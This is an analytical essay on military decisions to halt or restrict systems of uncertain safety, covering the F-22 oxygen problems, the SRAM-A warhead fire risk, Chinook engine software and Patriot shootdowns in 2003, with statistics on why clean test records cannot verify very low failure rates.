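On 16 November 2010, Captain Jeffrey Haney died when his F-22 hit a mountainside during a night training flight from Elmendorf. The Air Force found that hot engine air had leaked and that Haney's oxygen supply cut off 20 seconds later (Everstine, 2015). Investigators could not excavate the site until the summer thaw, so for months they could not say whether hypoxia had killed him.

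In January 2011, Air Combat Command set up a safety board led by a general to review the oxygen system. It also limited the F-22 to 25,000 feet and told pilots to select MAX, the setting that delivers the most oxygen. Both orders made sense if pilots were short of oxygen, but the incidents became more frequent. Pilots reported four between 28 April and 3 May, and at least three of the aircraft involved came from Elmendorf.

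Four incidents in six days would be very unlikely by chance. The F-22s flew about 25,000 hours in the year after they returned to flight. If they flew at a similar pace in spring 2011, they would have flown about 400 hours in those six days, and at the previous rate about 0.06 incidents would be expected. Something had probably changed, either in what pilots were breathing or in how readily they reported symptoms.

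The MAX setting may have contributed to the pilots' symptoms. The blood absorbs nitrogen slowly, so the nitrogen in ordinary air holds open the tiny sacs in the lungs. When a pilot breathes nearly pure oxygen, the blood absorbs the oxygen and some of the sacs collapse. Hard turns make this worse. Pilots then cough as the sacs reopen, which F-22 crews called "Raptor cough". Lyon told Congress that the order to use MAX had contributed to a further increase in symptoms. Together, the two precautions had given pilots the most oxygen-rich mixture at the altitudes where they had the least need for it. By 2012 the Air Force was instead telling pilots to use the lower, automatic setting below 30,000 feet.

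### The decision to stop

General William Fraser, then head of Air Combat Command, ordered the halt. The fullest account of the reasons comes from Lyon's testimony 16 months later. Lyon conceded that pilots had reported incidents on fewer than 0.1 per cent of flights, but said that even this did not meet the Air Force's safety standards. He said the risk posed by "uncertainty and ambiguity" had "exceeded our threshold". He attributed the decision to the open questions about Haney's crash, the cluster of incidents, what investigators had learned by then, and the concerns of F-22 pilots and maintainers.

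The true proportion was about 0.016 per cent (fourteen incidents in roughly 90,000 flights), well below 0.1 per cent. Lyon did not give a number for the threshold either, so the decision rested on Fraser's judgement. No one had found a failed part or traced a death to the oxygen system, so this is probably the clearest case of a military halt ordered on doubt alone.

The stand-down was still a reasonable decision. Every pilot who had reported symptoms had landed safely, but a pilot who passed out would probably have crashed, because the F-22 had no automatic system to steer it away from the ground. Because the cause was unknown, nobody could say whether the next incident would be as mild as the earlier ones, and Fraser had no estimate of the risk of continuing to fly. The V-22 program, by contrast, kept flying after ten gear failures in flight partly because engineers understood those failures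 well enough to estimate the risk.

The Air Force could also do without the F-22 for a while. It did not fly in combat until September 2014, and F-15s and F-16s could take over its air defence duties at home.

The Air Force had made the opposite choice with the F-16 in the 1980s. Pilots were dying when they flew into the ground during mock combat, and at first nobody knew why. Lyon, who flew F-16s at the time, told reporters that the Air Force kept flying them because the country needed the aircraft. Tests later showed that hard turns drained blood from pilots' heads and made them pass out. Uncertainty alone did not force the Air Force to ground the F-22, and a commander who needed the aircraft more might have kept it flying.

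Fraser's order also had an exception. In late August, Hurricane Irene turned towards Langley, the F-22 base in Virginia, and the wing flew all 28 of its available F-22s to Indiana. At the earlier incident rate, the 56 flights there and back carried about a 0.6 per cent chance of one unexplained incident. Leaving the jets at Langley would have exposed aircraft worth more than $140 million each to the storm. The wing's commander, Colonel Kevin Robbins, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a stand-down did not mean the jet could not fly.

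### What the engineers ruled out

The safety board reported on 10 May that it could not find a root cause. In June the Air Force gave the wider inquiry to its Scientific Advisory Board, a body of outside experts. Martin's nine-member panel worked from two hypotheses, that pilots were getting too little oxygen or that something toxic was contaminating their oxygen supply.

Engineers had been testing both ideas since the winter. Lyon's testimony describes the main tests, three of which began before the halt:

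| Test | Dates in 2011 | What engineers ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Navy tests of the oxygen generator with carbon monoxide, and surveys at every F-22 base | January–March | Dangerous carbon monoxide; the highest reading on an F-22 was 26 parts per million, about half the US limit for a working day |
| Attempts to make the generator release a surge of nitrogen | From March | Surges large enough to cut oxygen to a worrying level |
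| First series of flights with a specially instrumented F-22 | March–May | Low pressure, electrical interruptions and generator faults |
| Air samples from three Elmendorf aircraft whose pilots had reported symptoms | May | Harmful levels of fuel, oil and similar vapours |
| Contaminated air fed into generators at a factory | May–June | Bursts of contaminants passing through to the pilot |
| Second series of flights, using an engine and a generator from aircraft involved in incidents | July–September | Oil vapour from a leaking engine, and too little air reaching the cockpit |

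These tests covered the aircraft thoroughly and showed that its machinery delivered enough clean air to the cockpit, but engineers had not measured what happened between the cockpit and the lungs of a pilot wearing a mask, a vest and several layers of flying clothes. They had tested the regulator that connects the aircraft to this equipment, and it performed exactly as designed.

The Advisory Board criticised the F-22's original development program for never modelling the oxygen supply from engine to mask, and for leaving the system out of its main simulator to save money. The Air Force had also let much of its expertise in flight physiology disappear. Staffing at the laboratory branch that studied human performance fell by 44 per cent between 1996 and 2000, while the service was preparing to send pilots routinely above 50,000 feet without full pressure suits.

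Over the summer, investigators recovered the flight data recorder from Haney's crash, and the Air Force Scientific Advisory Board concluded from it that the oxygen delivery system had not caused the accident. The Air Force said Haney crashed because he lost track of where the aircraft was heading while trying to restore his oxygen by pulling the emergency ring. One of the main reasons for the halt was therefore at least partly mistaken.

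But in 2013 the Defense Department's Inspector General found that the Air Force had presented no evidence for its view that Haney had not lacked oxygen, Everstine reports. Even if the Air Force was right, an automatic backup would have spared Haney the task that distracted him. The recorder data showed that the oxygen system did not start the emergency, but the lack of an automatic backup still looks like part of the reason he died.

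### Flying again to find the cause

The second series of test flights was unlikely to reproduce an incident. Martin said it had 14 flights, and that statisticians had warned his panel not to expect an incident. At one incident per 9,000 flights, the chance of seeing one in 14 flights is about one in 640. An even chance would require more than 6,000 flights, which a single test aircraft could not fly in any reasonable time.

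Eventually, the halt was preventing investigators from collecting the evidence they needed. The Advisory Board recommended that the whole fleet return to flight under conditions that would protect pilots and gather data. The Air Force was also worried about pilots' skills. Crews at Langley could use simulators two or three times a week, but those at Elmendorf and at Holloman in New Mexico had to travel to them and managed only two or three sessions a month. Meanwhile, Langley's maintenance technicians completed a year's worth of upgrades in the first two months of the halt.

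The F-22s resumed flying on 21 September 2011. Technicians had to inspect every aircraft's life-support system before its first flight and daily afterwards. Until then, the oxygen generator had needed no routine maintenance. Medical staff took pilots' blood samples and tested their lungs to provide baselines for comparison after any incident. Pilots wore a finger sensor that measured the oxygen in their blood, breathed through a charcoal filter meant to catch contaminants, and had orders to end the flight at the first symptom. The Air Force lifted the 25,000-foot limit that had applied before the halt.

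None of these conditions required finding the cause. General Norton Schwartz, the Air Force chief of staff, said in September that investigators had no "smoking gun" but argued that they now knew enough to manage the risk.

The incidents continued. On 20 October, a pilot at Langley reported symptoms, and both Langley and Elmendorf stopped flying for a few days. By 8 March 2012, pilots had reported 11 unexplained incidents in fewer than 10,000 flights, about ten times the rate before the halt. Ground staff had reported six more. Lyon attributed the rise mainly to the order to report any symptom, and this must account for some of it. But the filter, which like the MAX setting was a precaution against the wrong cause, also made breathing harder, and nobody had told the pilots that it would.

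At the March 2012 press conference, a reporter asked whether pilots were running an unnecessary risk while the cause was unknown. Lyon replied, "Absolutely not," which was too confident. The Air Force removed the filter soon afterwards, once laboratories had found no significant contamination in used filters.

Some pilots did not share Lyon's confidence. In May 2012, Major Jeremy Gordon and Captain Joshua Wilson of the Virginia Air National Guard said on *60 Minutes* that they had experienced hypoxia and would not fly the F-22. Gordon said that he had trained for mechanical failures and enemy threats, but had no control over what came through the tube strapped to his face. Open refusal seems to have been rare. In September, Lyon told Congress that one pilot in the F-22 force was off flying duty at his own request.

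### The vest

The breakthrough came from the Navy's Experimental Diving Unit, which joined the inquiry through Major Marsha Mitchum, a flight surgeon at Langley who had been working independently with Duke University and a Navy laboratory. Diving equipment can supply enough gas and still exhaust a diver if it is hard to breathe through. In March 2012, the unit tested the F-22's hoses, connectors, regulator and mask together and judged that breathing through them took too much effort at high breathing rates.

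Tests with pilots in altitude chambers and a centrifuge then pointed to the vest. It was meant to inflate only in hard turns, at four times the force of gravity or more. On the F-22, the constant slight pressure in the breathing system inflated it early and kept it inflated, so pilots were trying to expand their chests against it throughout the flight. F-15 and F-16 pilots had worn the same vest without this problem because their aircraft did not supply constant pressure.

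The best evidence came from centrifuge tests on the ground, where two of the first 12 pilots experienced their hypoxia symptoms again. Measurements also showed that pilots took shallower, slower breaths with the vest on. Lyon's task force concluded that the vest, the filter, resistance in the hoses and too much oxygen at low altitude had combined to cause the symptoms. NASA engineers reviewed the work and largely agreed. They added that F-22 pilots had come to regard laboured breathing and coughing as normal, much as NASA had once grown used to foam falling off the space shuttle's fuel tank.

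The record of incidents supports this explanation less well than the Air Force suggested. Lyon told Congress that pilots had flown more than 10,000 times since 8 March without an unexplained incident. But the Air Force did not remove the filter until at least April, or the vest until 8 June, so the quiet period began before either change. Even at the rate before the halt, 10,000 flights would produce only about one unexplained incident, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none. The quiet months show that the surge in incidents after the F-22 returned to flight had ended, but they are weak evidence that the original problem had gone.

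Representative Roscoe Bartlett, who chaired the hearing and had worked as a Navy physiologist, thought fear explained much of the problem. A pilot who worries about hypoxia breathes faster without noticing, which lowers carbon dioxide in the blood and produces almost the same symptoms. The incidents after the F-22 returned to flight all came from two bases, Elmendorf, where Haney had served, and Langley, where pilots particularly distrusted the filter. But crews at both bases also wore bulky cold-weather clothing that could tighten the vest, so the pattern fits the mechanical explanation too. The two causes probably worked together, because a vest that restricts breathing gives an anxious pilot a reason to breathe harder. The vest cannot explain the symptoms among ground staff, which Lyon attributed to causes other than the aircraft.

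### The fixes and the last limits

In May 2012, Defense Secretary Leon Panetta ordered the Air Force to speed up work on an automatic backup oxygen supply and to take F-22s off air defence alert in Alaska until they had it. He also ordered that training flights stay close to places to land, and the Air Force set the limit at 30 minutes' flying time. After removing the vest, the Air Force also limited training flights to 44,000 feet, because the vest would have protected pilots if the cockpit suddenly lost pressure higher up.

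Engineers redesigned the vest's valve so that the vest would stay deflated in ordinary flight, with delivery planned for the end of 2012. The backup supply took longer to install. Technicians needed about 20 days for each aircraft and started with those in Alaska. Everstine reports that aircraft without it remained under altitude and distance limits, and that the last one received it in April 2015. The distance limit that followed Panetta's order therefore lasted almost three years for the last aircraft, far longer than the halt.

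The backup addressed a different danger from the one that had prompted the halt. It protects pilots whose oxygen supply fails, but most of the pilots who reported symptoms had a working supply and could not breathe it in easily enough. The Air Force still had good reason to install it, because the cooling system that feeds the oxygen generator was shutting down more often than its designers had expected. The backup and the other planned changes, including the new valve and a system to prevent crashes into the ground, would cost an estimated $82.5 million.

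Hypoxia-like incidents did not stop completely. Pilots reported four in 2013, all in aircraft still waiting for the backup, and one each in 2014 and 2015 in aircraft that had it. Colonel Peter Fesler, by then commander of the fighter wing at Langley, said this was in line with the historical rates of other aircraft.

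## Missiles and helicopters whose safety could not be shown

The Air Force stopped flying the F-22 after pilots reported symptoms that nobody could explain. The US Defense Department had even less evidence in June 1990, when it took a nuclear missile called the SRAM-A off its alert bombers. No SRAM-A had ever scattered plutonium in an accident, so the department relied on engineers' analysis of what a fire would do to the warhead. In Britain, the doubt was about the software in Chinook helicopters. Royal Air Force (RAF) squadrons flew one model while the military's own test pilots would not, and the Ministry of Defence later kept another model out of service for about eight years.

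### What a fire could do to the SRAM-A

B-52, B-1B and FB-111 bombers carried the SRAM-A, a short-range missile with a nuclear warhead. Some stood on alert at their bases, fuelled, loaded and ready to take off within minutes. Crews practised starting the engines with the weapons aboard, and other aircraft took off and landed nearby, so an engine fire or a runway crash could put burning fuel next to a warhead.

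That warhead, the W69, had a plutonium core inside a shell of high explosive. The shell can cause a nuclear explosion only if it detonates evenly all round and squeezes the core. If a fire sets it off at one point, a nuclear explosion is unlikely, but the blast turns the plutonium into dust fine enough to breathe in. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a House Armed Services Committee report written by a panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, estimated that the dust would contaminate roughly 100 square kilometres and cost half a billion dollars or more to clean up. If the plutonium merely burned, the contaminated area would be about one square kilometre.

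The W69 used an ordinary explosive, which detonates in an impact at about 100 miles per hour. Newer warheads used an insensitive explosive, which detonates only at about 1,200 miles per hour but holds a third less energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it.

Fire also threatened the warhead's electrical system. Heat can char plastic insulation until it conducts, or melt solder so that current bypasses a safety device. A stray current might then arm the weapon. In 1972 engineers at Sandia, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, developed a defence that put two switches, called strong links, between the firing circuit and any outside power. One closes only when the crew enters a specific code, and the other only when it senses the motion of a real flight to the target. The design also included a weak link, a part that the warhead cannot fire without and that fails at a lower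 temperature than the strong links.

Drell's panel reported that tests gave confidence that a single strong link would fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If the failures of two such links are independent, both will fail in fewer than one accident in a million, the limit defence officials set in 1968 for an accidental nuclear detonation. The W69 did not have this system.

### The Fowler letter and fifteen years of delay

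Sandia National Laboratories began reviewing older weapons in 1970. On 15 November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, reported the results in a letter to Major General Ernest Graves of the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of building nuclear weapons. Sandia's *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reproduces the letter. Fowler explained that the designers of most aircraft-carried weapons had expected them to stay in storage bunkers except for a few short journeys. In the early 1960s the Air Force had begun keeping many of them on alert instead, and no one could rely on their safety devices in the accidents that alert made possible. He recommended that the government retire seven types or fit them with two independent safety devices. The seven included the SRAM's warhead, which had entered service less than three years earlier.

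Fowler wrote mainly about accidental nuclear explosions, while the public argument in 1990 was mostly about scattered plutonium. But the same fire could cause either, and Drell's panel traced the warnings about the W69 back to 1974.

Officials mostly stalled, according to the National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents. Its account draws on a history by William Stevens, a former Sandia safety manager. Sandia's engineers mounted burnt and crushed weapon parts on a board and took it to briefings. Some officials reacted angrily because they saw the briefing as an attack on their management of the stockpile. They included Donald Cotter, who chaired the committee that linked the Pentagon to the weapons builders.

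On 15 September 1980, fuel from a wing tank burned for almost three hours on a B-52 at Grand Forks, North Dakota. A 26-mile-per-hour wind blew the flames away from the bomb bay, where the aircraft was almost certainly carrying SRAM-As. The Seattle Times' *Nearly A Nuclear Disaster* (1991) describes closed testimony given to the Senate in 1988 by Roger Batzel, then director of the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. Batzel said that if the wind had blown the fire into the bomb bay, the explosives would have detonated, and that the result could in one respect have been "probably worse than Chernobyl". Defence officials played this down, saying that the Air Force would have fought the fire more drastically if the wind had been different.

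A crude estimate shows why the laboratories were worried. If Grand Forks was the only such fire in the SRAM-A's 18 years on alert, and the wind would carry the flames to the missiles in one fire out of four (a guess), the Air Force should have expected to scatter plutonium about once every 70 years, a 1.4 per cent chance in any given year. That is a high rate for an event that could contaminate a populated area and cost half a billion dollars.

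Official reviews in 1985 and 1988 criticised the slow pace of safety work. The second concluded that the potential for an accident would stay unacceptably high until the government resolved the outstanding problems. The Air Force imposed restrictions but left the missiles on the aircraft. By 1990 it had adopted a safer way of running bomber engines during maintenance checks, and it required certain officers and the base fire department to know about any exercise involving alert bombers.

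### Two weeks in 1990

On 23 May 1990 the directors of all three weapons laboratories told a Senate subcommittee that the SRAM-A missile should come off alert bombers. According to The Roanoke Times (1990), they made the recommendation in impromptu testimony, and it seemed to surprise the Defense and Energy Departments, which shared responsibility for nuclear safety. The Air Force replied that the missile was safe.

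The Pentagon refused the next day. Its spokesman, Pete Williams, said that the missile met every current safety standard and that it would be "unwise and premature" to act before a safety study finished that summer, according to Stars and Stripes' *Nuclear missiles to stay on planes* (1990). Another official called the directors' views "certainly not authoritative". On 8 June, before the study was finished, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the missiles off the alert bombers. Stars and Stripes' *Bombers' missiles ordered removed* (1990) says that he had met the directors and received additional information, which he did not describe. Cheney still maintained that the missile posed no hazard to the public.

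The directors were mainly describing what would happen if a hot enough fire reached a missile, while the Air Force was arguing that its procedures made such a fire very unlikely. They could both be right, and there was no accident record that could establish how unlikely such a fire was. Williams treated the unfinished study as a reason to leave the missiles where they were. Drell's panel, which reported in December, took the opposite view. It held that in a safety dispute, those who claim a weapon is safe should have to prove it, and that a lack of evidence that it is unsafe should not be enough.

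The panel also admitted that this burden is hard to meet, because it is physically impossible to confirm, for every contingency, that a risk is as low as one in a million or one in a billion. It proposed looking for the largest dangers and designing them out, and setting up "red teams" of engineers to challenge each weapon's safety case.

The delay was long partly because of who had the power to decide. NAVAIR can ground an aircraft on its own engineers' advice, but the weapons laboratories could only advise, and the committee that reviewed each weapon's safety had a chairman from the service that used it. As a result, no one could act on a doubt until it reached a cabinet secretary, which took more than 15 years.

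### Did the end of the Cold War make the halt cheaper?

It almost certainly did. The SRAM-A's main job was to destroy Soviet air defences so that bombers could get through, and by June 1990 the Berlin Wall had been open for seven months. One of the three directors argued that easing tensions were themselves a reason to reconsider keeping the missile on alert. Williams objected that this went beyond science. He was correct, but the director was right to raise it, because any decision to halt has to weigh what the force would lose.

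The Air Force also did not lose much because it was giving up only one of several weapons, a reason that had little to do with the Cold War. Alert bombers stayed on alert after Cheney's order, carrying longer-range missiles and free-fall bombs.

Neither fact explains the timing, because the Soviet threat did not change between 24 May and 8 June. Public pressure did change, because three laboratory directors had unanimously said in public what their engineers had been saying in private, and senators and newspapers had taken it up. The evidence about the hazard had also grown somewhat stronger. Drell's panel noted that computers could now model an explosion in three dimensions, and the results showed that for some warheads, accidental nuclear detonation was more likely than designers had believed. The panel kept the names of those warheads secret. The most likely explanation is that the thaw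 made removal militarily acceptable and publicity prompted it.

Cheney's order was more a restriction than a full halt, because it covered only alert aircraft and left the missiles in the reserve stockpile. The panel thought this was a mistake, since crews would then load the missiles in a crisis, when everyone was hurried and an accident would do the most harm. By the end of 1990 Cheney had made the peacetime ban permanent. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush took all the bombers off alert. The planned successor, which had a safer warhead, was cancelled that year. The National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Boeing AGM-131A SRAM II* attributes the cancellation to arms control and trouble with the missile's motor.

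### The Chinook HC.2 and its engine software

The RAF's HC.2 was an upgrade of its older Chinook, a large transport helicopter with two rotors and two engines. The upgrade included a new engine control system, FADEC (full authority digital engine control), in which software controls how much fuel each engine gets. An engine loses power if it gets too little fuel, while too much can make the engine and rotors spin fast enough to damage themselves, as happened to a Chinook during a ground test of the system in Delaware in 1989.

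Having two engines normally protects a crew because both are unlikely to fail at once. It protects them less when both engines run the same code, because the same conditions could trigger the same software fault in each.

The Ministry of Defence's aircraft test centre at Boscombe Down wanted the software verified before it would recommend the helicopter for service. A contractor, EDS-Scicon, was to do this by static analysis, in which engineers trace the paths a program can take, without running it, and check them against the specification. In 1993 the reviewers reportedly gave up after finding 485 anomalies (some accounts say 486) in the first 18 per cent of the code. At that density, the whole program would have contained about 2,700.

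An anomaly here is anything that does not match what the reviewer expected. It may be a dangerous error or a comment that misdescribes a harmless line, so the 485 anomalies cannot all be assumed to be dangerous. The ministry argued that none had proved to be a threat to safety, and that the code had not been written to suit this kind of analysis. This is a reasonable defence of the software's behaviour, but the software was still unverified. Reviewers who could not follow the program well enough to finish reading it could not say what the remaining 82 per cent would do. Boscombe Down wanted the manufacturer to rewrite the code.

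The RAF released the Chinook to service anyway. A campaigner's site, *chinook zd576 mull of kintyre 2 june 1994*, dates the formal release to 22 November 1993 and argues that the release falsely assured pilots that the airworthiness requirements had been met. The release limited the helicopter's weight, reportedly so that it could stay in the air on one engine if the software shut down the other.

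Over the following months, engines on the new model surged or ran down, and no one could find out why. Boscombe Down's test pilots stopped flying it on 7 March 1994, resumed on 20 April, and stopped again on 1 June, but the squadrons kept flying it. Campaign4Change, a blog that has followed the case for years, quotes a draft memo that a senior RAF officer signed days after the Mull of Kintyre crash. The officer complained that Boscombe Down's "ongoing stance" contrasted sharply with the efforts of the front line.

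### Why flying hours cannot verify the software

Flying the helicopter without a software failure could show that its software was good enough, but only after a very large number of hours. That is the problem with the RAF's position, despite its obvious appeal.

Suppose that a system has some fixed probability p of failing in each trial, and that trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest value of p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance equal to 5 per cent:

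(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), so np = −ln 0.05, which is about 3. Statisticians therefore use the rule that after n trials with no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

If a helicopter completes 1,000 test flights without a software failure, the bound on its failure rate is 3/1,000, so the true rate could still be as high as one failure in every 333 flights. To show that the rate is below one per million flight hours, the fleet would have to fly three million hours without a failure. Thirty helicopters that each fly 300 hours a year would need 333 years to do that, and 333,000 years to show that they meet the airliner standard of one per billion.

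The V-22 fleet went 127,000 hours without a clutch incident. By the same rule, that record alone shows only that the rate is probably below about 24 incidents per million hours.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Ricky Butler and George Finelli calculated how long it would take to test flight software. For a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be no more than one in a billion, testing a single copy to that level would take more than a million years, and testing ten thousand copies at once would still take 114 years.

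Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Unlike a metal part, which wears a little differently each time, a program does the same thing whenever it is given the same inputs in the same state. A thousand routine flights in calm weather may therefore amount to only a few distinct trials, and the fault may lie in a combination of inputs that no test pilot has produced. Correcting a fault also creates a new program, so strictly the engineers have to start counting trials again.

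The designers of the strong links avoided the problem by using two links and multiplying their failure rates. About 3,000 tests without a failure can show that one link fails less than once in a thousand, so two together meet the one-in-a-million limit. Testing the pair directly would take three million trials. Software engineers have tried the same approach by having separate teams write several versions of a program and letting the versions vote. Butler and Finelli objected that this works only if the versions fail independently, which nobody can confirm without the same impossible amount of testing.

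They had good experimental grounds for doubt. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programs written separately to one specification and ran each on a million test cases. Different programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because programmers tend to find the same parts of a problem difficult. There is better evidence that the strong links fail independently, since one responds to a code and the other to motion, and engineers can burn and crush them to see what happens.

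Testing is still useful because it finds faults and can show quite quickly that a bad system is bad. But when the acceptable failure rate is very low, a clean test record cannot verify that a system meets it, whether the system is an AI model or an engine controller. The remaining option is to examine how the system works, which the reviewers of the HC.2's code had tried and failed to do.

### The crash on the Mull of Kintyre

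On 2 June 1994, the day after the test pilots stopped flying for the second time, an HC.2, serial number ZD576, took off from Northern Ireland for Inverness. It flew into a hillside in cloud on the Mull of Kintyre, in south-west Scotland, killing all 29 people aboard. Four were crew, and the 25 passengers were members of Northern Ireland's security and intelligence community.

Channel 4 (2011) reported that the pilots, Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had begged to fly the older Mark 1 helicopter instead, and that Cook had changed his life insurance a few days before the crash. Two senior RAF officers nevertheless found both men grossly negligent in 1995.

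Those officers argued that the crew had been negligent before anything could have gone wrong with the aircraft, so the cause of what happened in the final seconds did not matter. Shortly before the impact, the crew had entered the next waypoint into the navigation computer, which suggested that they were in control and had no emergency. By then they were flying fast and low towards high ground hidden in cloud.

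The case for a software fault rests on the HC.2's record. Campaign4Change points out that engines on other HC.2s had surged and run down without leaving any trace of a fault, so the lack of traces in the wreckage proves little. The aircraft carried neither a flight data recorder nor a cockpit voice recorder, so nobody would know if an engine had surged as the crew tried to turn or slow down. Malcolm Rifkind, the defence secretary who had accepted the verdict against the pilots, later changed his mind and said that officials had not told him about the system's problems.

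The software probably did not cause the crash. Accident investigators found that both engines were running at similar power when the helicopter hit the ground, which would be unlikely if the software had just shut one down or sent it out of control. The crew made no distress call. To have caused the crash, a software fault would also have had to occur in the few seconds before the helicopter reached the hill. However, investigators could not rule out a brief engine problem or a jammed flight control, because the impact and fire had destroyed so much evidence.

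In *The Mull of Kintyre Review*, Philip, Forsyth and colleagues (2011) did not try to decide between these accounts. The RAF's rules allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever", and the reviewers concluded that the evidence did not meet that standard. They recommended that the ministry set the finding aside and consider apologising to the pilots' families (UK Parliament, *Statement on Mull of Kintyre review*, 2011). Defence Secretary Liam Fox announced the review's publication to the Commons on 13 July 2011 (Hansard, *Mull of Kintyre Review*, 2011) and accepted its conclusions.

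Bereaved families have since moved the argument from the pilots to the decision to fly. In 2025 they began legal action to obtain a judge-led public inquiry, which the ministry had refused, and access to files that the government has closed until 2094. The ministry says the files contain personal information. The families' organisation, the Chinook Justice Campaign, publishes documents that it says prove the helicopter was not airworthy, and asks who authorised the flight. It also quotes the Philip review's observation that people did not understand what was causing the HC.2's malfunctions.

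The families' question does not depend on what caused the crash. Even if the software played no part, the RAF was still flying passengers in a helicopter whose engine control nobody had verified and whose test pilots had stopped work the day before. It could easily have put the intelligence staff on another aircraft or divided them among several. In the terms of the inequality, the loss from an accident on that flight was unusually large and the loss from using a substitute was unusually small, so the case for keeping the fleet flying, whatever its general merits, was weak for this trip.

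### The Chinook HC.3

In 1995 the ministry ordered eight more Chinooks for special forces, to a new standard called the HC.3. Britain's National Audit Office, which examines public spending for Parliament, described what happened next in *Battlefield Helicopters* (2004) and *Chinook Mk3 Helicopters* (2008).

To save money, the ministry had chosen a cockpit that mixed older analogue instruments with new digital displays, a combination unique to these eight aircraft. Its contract did not require the suppliers to provide the documents and code that British officials would need to assess the software. Boeing delivered what the contract specified, and the ministry then found that it lacked the evidence to show that the software met British military standards.

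Officials therefore cleared the HC.3 to fly only above 500 feet and in weather clear enough for pilots to navigate by sight. For a helicopter meant to carry special forces at low level in the dark, this was almost as bad as a grounding. The aircraft, which had cost about £259 million, went into storage.

The ministry first planned to fix the digital cockpit. In March 2007, with British forces in Afghanistan short of helicopters, it decided instead to replace it with the cockpit from the HC.2, for about £90 million more. The National Audit Office put the total cost at more than £422 million. The converted aircraft began to become available around 2010, more than a decade after they were originally due to enter service.

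The ministry paid to remove the HC.3's displays because it could not prove that they were safe, although nobody had shown that they were wrong. Drell's panel had recommended the same rule for nuclear weapons.

### Why the RAF flew one and not the other

The simplest explanation is that the RAF already depended on the HC.2 when the doubts arose, and had never depended on the HC.3. By 1994 it was converting its entire Chinook fleet to the HC.2, and according to Campaign4Change it wanted as many Chinooks as it could get. The RAF could leave the HC.3 in a hangar without losing any transport it already had, but stopping the HC.2 would have taken away transport that units were using every day.

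The best evidence for this comes from within the HC.2 case. Test pilots and squadron pilots had the same helicopter, software and malfunctions in the same week, but only the test pilots stopped flying. Stopping delayed a trials programme at Boscombe Down but would have cancelled operations in the squadrons. The comparison is imperfect because finding reasons not to fly is part of a test centre's job, but it holds the technical evidence constant, unlike a comparison between the two models.

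Dependence does not fully explain these decisions. The pilots' request for a Mark 1 suggests that an older Chinook was still obtainable for some flights in June 1994. And if need alone had decided the matter, the HC.3 would have entered service unmodified when the war in Afghanistan made helicopters scarce. By 2007 the need was severe, yet the ministry spent three more years and £90 million replacing the cockpit.

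Another explanation, and the one the auditors' findings support most directly, is that the ministry's contract had not secured the evidence needed to assess the HC.3. This explains why the HC.3 was not verified, but not why the two helicopters were treated differently. Reviewers had seen some of the HC.2's code and disliked it, so the HC.2 would have been harder to clear if officials had gone by the evidence alone.

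The Mull of Kintyre crash may have made officials more cautious. The HC.3s arrived in late 2001, a year after a Commons committee had criticised the ministry's handling of the crash and a few months before a House of Lords committee rejected the verdict against the pilots. Any official who cleared another Chinook with unverified software would have known what the last such clearance had led to. The dates fit this explanation well, but the evidence for it is circumstantial.

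Restrictions also allowed officials to keep the unverified HC.2 useful, which they could not do for the HC.3. A weight limit gave the HC.2 some protection if an engine failed and still let it do most of its work. The HC.3's displays were safe only if it flew where pilots did not need them, which ruled out the missions for which the ministry had bought it.

The squadrons probably kept flying in 1994 mainly because the military depended on their helicopters. The HC.3 was at first kept out of service, probably mainly because there was no useful restriction under which it could fly. Its continued absence after 2006 is harder to explain without the crash. The war increased the pressure to put the helicopters into service, and the ministry responded by buying a cockpit it already knew how to clear for flight.

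## What armed forces did when automated systems failed

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system uses software to help judge which objects in the sky are hostile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, those judgements were wrong twice, and Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Commanders kept using the batteries but restricted them after each shootdown, the second time so tightly that they could hardly fire.

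### How Patriot picks a target

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answers an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal. This signal is a radio challenge, and equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply to it automatically.

In semi-automatic mode, the Patriot missile system launches nothing until an operator authorises it, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had by then worked on Patriot for more than 35 years.

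Patriot's automatic mode took its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where there are far more aircraft to confuse with missiles, so the Army told crews not to use automatic mode when it fielded the system in 1984. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle every step, and crews switched the mode on against Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 Gulf War.

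Hawley thinks the Army came out of the 1991 Gulf War overconfident. In 1992 he wrote a paper warning against relying on the Patriot's automatic mode, but it had no effect. The Army later reduced the training and experience of Patriot crews.

### The Tornado

In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation (radar-homing) missile flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, and killed both men aboard the Tornado.

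The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out the British inquiry's eight contributory factors. The computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered missiles from around the world, when only Iraq's mattered. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a loss of power that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could not see the wider air picture, which might have shown them a friendly aircraft. The ministry uses "autonomous" to mean that the battery was working apart from its headquarters, not that the computer was acting alone.

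According to the ministry, the crew launched the missile themselves, relying on a symbol on a screen. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

### A restriction that failed

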